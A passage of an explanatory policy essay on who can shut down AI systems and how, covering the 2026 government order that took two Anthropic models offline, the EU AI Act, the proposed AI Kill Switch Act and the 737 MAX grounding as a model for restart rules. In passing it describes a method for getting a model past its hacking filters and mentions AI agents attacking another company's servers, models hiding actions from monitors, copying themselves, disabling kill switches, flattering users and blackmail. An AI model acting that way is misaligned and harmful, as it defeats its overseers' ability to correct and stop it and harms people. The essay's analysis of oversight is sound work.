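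Competition makes stopping more costly, because a company that pauses alone can lose customers to rivals. Rules that apply to every developer reduce this problem. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting for the most advanced systems.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A customer may also see the developer's control over a model as a danger. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

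The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This is a reasonable concern for a military customer, since a supplier that can change or withdraw a model could disrupt an operation that depends on it. Anthropic contends that it had asked for limits on two uses and that the government punished it for saying so.

Each side has won once in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the government's security argument. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation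 Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The dispute complicates the case for letting developers stop their models, because the power that would let Anthropic halt a malfunctioning model could also let it interrupt a customer's work. The customer could keep its own emergency stop in the harness, but might not recognise a fault that the developer would. Other developers may also conclude that they could lose government business by insisting on limits.

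### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

If someone who doesn't profit from the system has the authority to stop it, they can weigh the whole $1 billion of harm. Before Piper Alpha, the UK's energy department oversaw both oil production and offshore safety. Cullen recommended moving responsibility for safety to a separate agency, the Health and Safety Executive. Energy Voice credits his recommendations with raising safety standards, but he made 106, so the effect of this one is unclear.

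Independence is of little use without information, as NASA's senior officials found. Perez therefore proposes that regulators and independent evaluators have an enforceable right to see the evidence needed to decide on a shutdown. In September 2026 California passed two laws that create a framework for outside evaluations and audits of AI systems. But if auditors can only report a danger, the company still decides whether to shut the system down.

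A limit is harder to dispute when the decision comes if everyone agreed on it beforehand. Thomas's testimony is good evidence for this, because he said a 53°F limit in the launch rules would have stopped Challenger's flight. But people can still disregard such limits. Mulloy repeatedly waived an existing restriction, Chevron's staff did not follow their own shutdown procedure, and airline pilots continue most unstable approaches.

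It therefore matters who can waive the limit. The Challenger commission found that nothing had required managers at every level to consider waivers. An AI company could require someone outside the project to approve waivers, but that person would also need protection from the sponsor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies coordinate checkpoints based on their models' capabilities and admit outside evaluators. Perez notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, but it is too early to know whether their companies will stop at a checkpoint.

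Employees need protection from punishment for stopping the system when the stop turns out to be unnecessary. Most justified stops will look unnecessary afterwards, as in the Knight Capital calculation, so punishing such stops would discourage employees from making the right decision.

The water company's crews did not have to justify stopping, and they stopped often, which is some direct evidence that protection works. Legal protection can be narrower. California prohibits employers from firing workers who refuse a task that violates a safety standard and creates a "real and apparent hazard". A worker who is honestly mistaken about the danger may not be covered.

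The evidence for training people to speak up is weaker. Havinga and colleagues cite research in which such training made people more willing to challenge their superiors in exercises, but note that the wider programmes it was part of have not been shown to improve safety.

They suggest giving workers another way to finish the job. An AI company could do this by keeping an older system or a team of people ready to take over. In the example at the start, the company expected to lose $10 million by continuing. If a backup reduced the cost of stopping from $20 million to $8 million, the company would have a financial reason to stop, even though it would still pay for only a fifth of the harm.

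## Who may order a shutdown, and what does the law require?

The main argument for letting a government order a shutdown is that a company may keep a dangerous system running if it would pay for only part of the damage. No US law gives officials a general power to stop an AI system. In June 2026 the government used export controls instead, and Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide within hours.

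### The order that took two models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had filters that blocked requests about hacking and some other dangerous subjects. Mythos had fewer filters and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to make Fable look for software flaws despite its filters. Amazon told the government on the evening of 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day went as follows, in US Eastern Time:

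- In the morning, officials talked to Anthropic for hours but could not persuade it to withdraw the model.
- At 1 p.m., the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at Anthropic.
- At 5:21 p.m., a written order arrived.
- By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

The order barred all foreign nationals from the models, including those who worked for Anthropic. Americans could have kept their access, but the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

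The government's letter cited national security without giving details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed the government was concerned about the method of bypassing Fable's filters. Nolan (2026) reports that officials also worried about unauthorised access from China. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

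Anthropic objected that the flaws Fable had found were minor and already known. The most worrying result in Amazon's report was a demonstration of how to exploit one of these flaws. Anthropic later gave the same task to at least eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all produced the demonstration. If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable took very little away from attackers. Anthropic had made this argument to officials on 12 June, but the officials could hardly have checked it in an afternoon.

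Stopping a system before checking it can be sensible, as it would have been for Knight Capital. But this check took more than two weeks, and Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable came back the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

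The episode shows that a government can stop a commercial model about a day after hearing of a problem, if the company obeys. The government's authority to do so is much less clear. Perez notes that the government never published the order or stated its legal basis. Axios reported that the White House sent the letter, but *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) cites an official who said the Commerce Department sent it. An executive order on AI from earlier that month did not specify who could halt a model and expressly declined to authorise compulsory licensing.

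OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request. But it said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One person told Axios that the Anthropic order had created "a de-facto licensing regime".

An export control is also a poor way to stop a model in an emergency, because it governs who may use the model, not whether it runs. If Fable itself had been out of control, an order that let Americans keep using it would not have stopped it.

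### What does the EU's AI Act require?

The EU's AI Act has three main provisions on stopping AI. Two apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety feature in a lift. The third applies to general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

| Provision | What it says | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e) | Developers must let the people overseeing a high-risk system interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
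| Article 26(5) | Organisations using a high-risk system must suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 93 | The European Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Since August 2026 |

The act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. On that timetable, the act does not yet require anyone to provide a stop button or use one.

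Suppose a supermarket chain uses AI to screen job applicants. Article 14 will require the developer to give the chain a way to halt the software. If the chain later has reason to believe that the software rejects women because of their sex, Article 26 will require it to suspend the software and tell the developer and the authorities. Article 26 does not specify which employee makes that decision. Perez criticises the stop-button rule in Article 14 for similar gaps, because it does not define a safe state or specify who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

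Neither article would have helped Summer Yue, because an agent that tidies an inbox is probably not a high-risk system under the act.

Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" a withdrawal, but a developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. This procedure suits a model with a lasting defect better than one that is causing damage now. Withdrawal has no effect on a model that was never on sale. OpenAI could have withdrawn every product it sold in Europe without stopping most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran on an unreleased model.

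### Korea, Vietnam and the forty instruments

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows the head of a government ministry to ask a company for an emergency stop if its service threatens people's lives or physical safety. The company must comply unless it has a justifiable reason not to. The rule covers services that are already running, but a company could spend the emergency arguing about whether its reason is justifiable.

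Under Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, which took effect in March 2026, developers and providers must urgently fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. The authorities can also require a suspension.

Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system. None fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve or when the system may run again. This fits his tentative finding, from a study of incidents, that legal authority was often what was missing.

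The count of seven understates what governments can do, because it leaves out general laws. The June order relied on export control law, and courts can issue injunctions against any kind of company. But officials who use such laws are limited to powers that legislators designed for other purposes.

Legislators find it easier to require a means of stopping than to specify when somebody must use it and on whose order. In 1893, for example, Congress ordered American railways to fit trains with brakes that let the driver control their speed.

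### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and if the company offers the system to outside customers and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A start-up with a powerful model and few customers would therefore be exempt, although the Secretary would review the definitions every year.

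The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that at least one of these had happened:

- Somebody or something sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system concealed its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
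- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended.

The last condition does not require harm, so a chatbot that had learned to flatter people to keep them talking could arguably meet it. However, the order would have to be proportionate, and the Secretary could choose a milder measure than a shutdown, such as suspending certain accounts.

In other ways, the bill is narrow. It allows an emergency order only after an incident has occurred, so a credible warning is not enough. The bill would probably not have authorised the June order against Anthropic, since Amazon's researchers had shown only that people might misuse Fable.

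The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing". Its supporters cite the attack on Hugging Face, but that attack began in a structured test, so if the bill had been law, OpenAI could have argued that it did not apply. The government could have answered that a test stops being one when it reaches another company's servers. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, so the exclusion can't have been a response to that case. Congress could now clarify the wording.

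The reporting deadline may cause more trouble in an emergency. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so it could meet the deadline and still tell the government about an attack like the one on Hugging Face long after it was over.

A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, and notify users where it could. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

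A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. Some companies might earn more than that from the system, so the fine would be a much stronger threat to the smallest companies the bill covers than to the largest. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which a large company would probably find harder to ignore.

The bill was still in committee on 26 November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Otherwise, Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, will have to introduce it again.

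### Who should hold the switch, and who should test it?

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, would require every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch controlled by its developer. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul thought the requirement too open-ended and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected that as a further delay.

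Paul's question is a good argument for a clear threshold, such as the one in the AI Kill Switch Act. It is a weaker argument against kill switches, since a clinic that relies on such software ought to be able to turn it off. The problem with Kennedy's approach is that the company deciding whether to shut down the system loses money by doing so.

California has considered a kill switch twice. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, which the R Street Institute quotes, he objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" and called for rules based on empirical evidence.

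Two years later, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Newsom returned to the idea. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, he told officials to study several possible changes to state law and report by 16 November. One was a kill switch for the most advanced models, with ongoing checks by an independent organisation that it works. The order does not itself make companies install anything, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

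Independent checks would address a weakness in the federal proposal. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to stop their systems and provides for an audit after an emergency order, but it does not require regular tests beforehand, so a faulty kill switch could go unnoticed until an emergency. California can't start independent checks quickly, because its officials have until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for the organisations that would do them.

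### Are government shutdown powers too dangerous?

Shutting down a widely used model would also disrupt the people who depend on it, a concern that TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises about businesses. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, customers lost access the same evening. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing a system down or moving its work to an earlier version. These provisions are sensible, but the bill does not guarantee that a hospital or power company will have a working backup. Organisations that can't manage without a model would need to arrange their own backup.

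Political abuse is a more serious danger. Before June, Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. In *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), officials said the company had failed to honour the executive order on AI and had not taken the matter seriously. Nobody has shown that the government acted out of hostility, but outsiders can't rule it out when officials publish neither the order nor its legal basis.

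The bill would improve on this by listing the permitted reasons for an order, requiring a report to Congress and allowing an appeal to a court. But the Secretary, whom the president appoints, would both issue the order and decide the first appeal. The condition about unintended goals is also broad enough to fit many systems. Faster review by a judge would be a better protection, provided the order stayed in force until the judge ruled.

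A kill switch could also attract attackers. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that under the bill, the government would send an order and the company would carry it out. There would be no central button, and officials would not get access to companies' servers. This removes the most tempting target, but an attacker could still break into a company's own shutdown controls or send it a forged order. The bill does not specify how a company should verify an order, though digital signatures would solve much of that problem.

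An order to a developer cannot reach copies on other people's computers. Semafor adds that a model might copy itself across the internet or disable its switch. SB 1047 partly addressed this problem by limiting a full shutdown to models and copies the developer controlled. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such limit, so a company that had published its model for download could not fully comply. Perez proposes an emergency power that also covers infrastructure, which could reach copies on rented servers but not on private machines.

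A kill switch can still be useful, even though this objection shows that it isn't enough. OpenAI controlled the model that its test agents ran on, and was able to stop them once it decided to.

The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make American AI companies less competitive. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, replied that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Customers may prefer a system that someone can stop reliably. But drivers control their own brakes, while this bill would also let a government official stop a company's system.

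### How regulators grounded the 737 MAX and let it fly again

Aviation regulators can legally order a more complete stop. The second 737 MAX crash happened on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators followed on 12 March. The US regulator, the FAA, grounded it on 13 March, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

The FAA's order grounded the two versions of the MAX then in service but not older 737s. Aircraft already in the air could finish their journeys but could not take off again with passengers. Airlines could get permission to fly empty aircraft elsewhere for storage or repair. The order therefore specified a safe state and a way to reach it, which an order to "shut down" an AI model may not do.

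The FAA had the legal authority to act earlier but judged that the risk could wait. After the first crash, in October 2018, it estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Before the aircraft could carry passengers again, the FAA required changes to the aircraft, their maintenance and their crews:

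- MCAS had to compare two sensors instead of trusting one. It could act only once each time the nose rose too far, and never so strongly that the pilots could not overcome it.
- Airlines had to separate some of the wiring that controls the tail.
- Pilots had to follow revised procedures and train in a simulator.
- Each grounded aircraft had to pass a sensor test and a flight without passengers.

The FAA published the proposed technical changes for public comment before it approved them. It also inspected newly built aircraft itself instead of delegating that work to Boeing. Regulators elsewhere made their own decisions. European regulators lifted their ban in January 2021, and no Chinese airline resumed passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

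The AI Kill Switch Act has nothing comparable. It would require the company to preserve the model and its records, which would help investigators. But it does not specify what the company would have to prove before restarting, who would test the repair, or whether the model could return in stages. A company that had fixed the fault would have to persuade the Secretary without knowing what evidence would be enough.

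Fable's return in 2026 was closer to that of the 737 MAX. Anthropic fixed a known fault, government researchers tested the new safeguards, and access returned in stages. But Anthropic and the government worked out the terms in private. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. Another developer facing the same order would not know what to prepare.

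Anthropic has since begun drafting a shared scale for such cases with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The company proposes to score each method of getting around a model's filters by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily people can find it. A government could use such scores to decide when to stop a model and when to let it return. It would need its own experts to do the scoring, because developers have a financial interest in low scores.

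Restart conditions are harder to write for AI than for aircraft. Engineers could trace the MAX's fault to particular software and check the replacement. If a regulator stopped a model for hiding its actions from a monitor, the developer could retrain it until it passed the same test. But that might not remove the underlying tendency, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and blackmail. The regulator would therefore need tests the developer had not seen, followed by a limited release with a clear trigger for stopping the model again.

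The restart rules would also have to cover a model's successors. Otherwise, a developer could easily avoid them by dropping the stopped model and releasing a new version with the same fault. Boeing could not abandon the MAX, because airlines had bought hundreds of them and ordered thousands more, but AI companies replace their models every few months.
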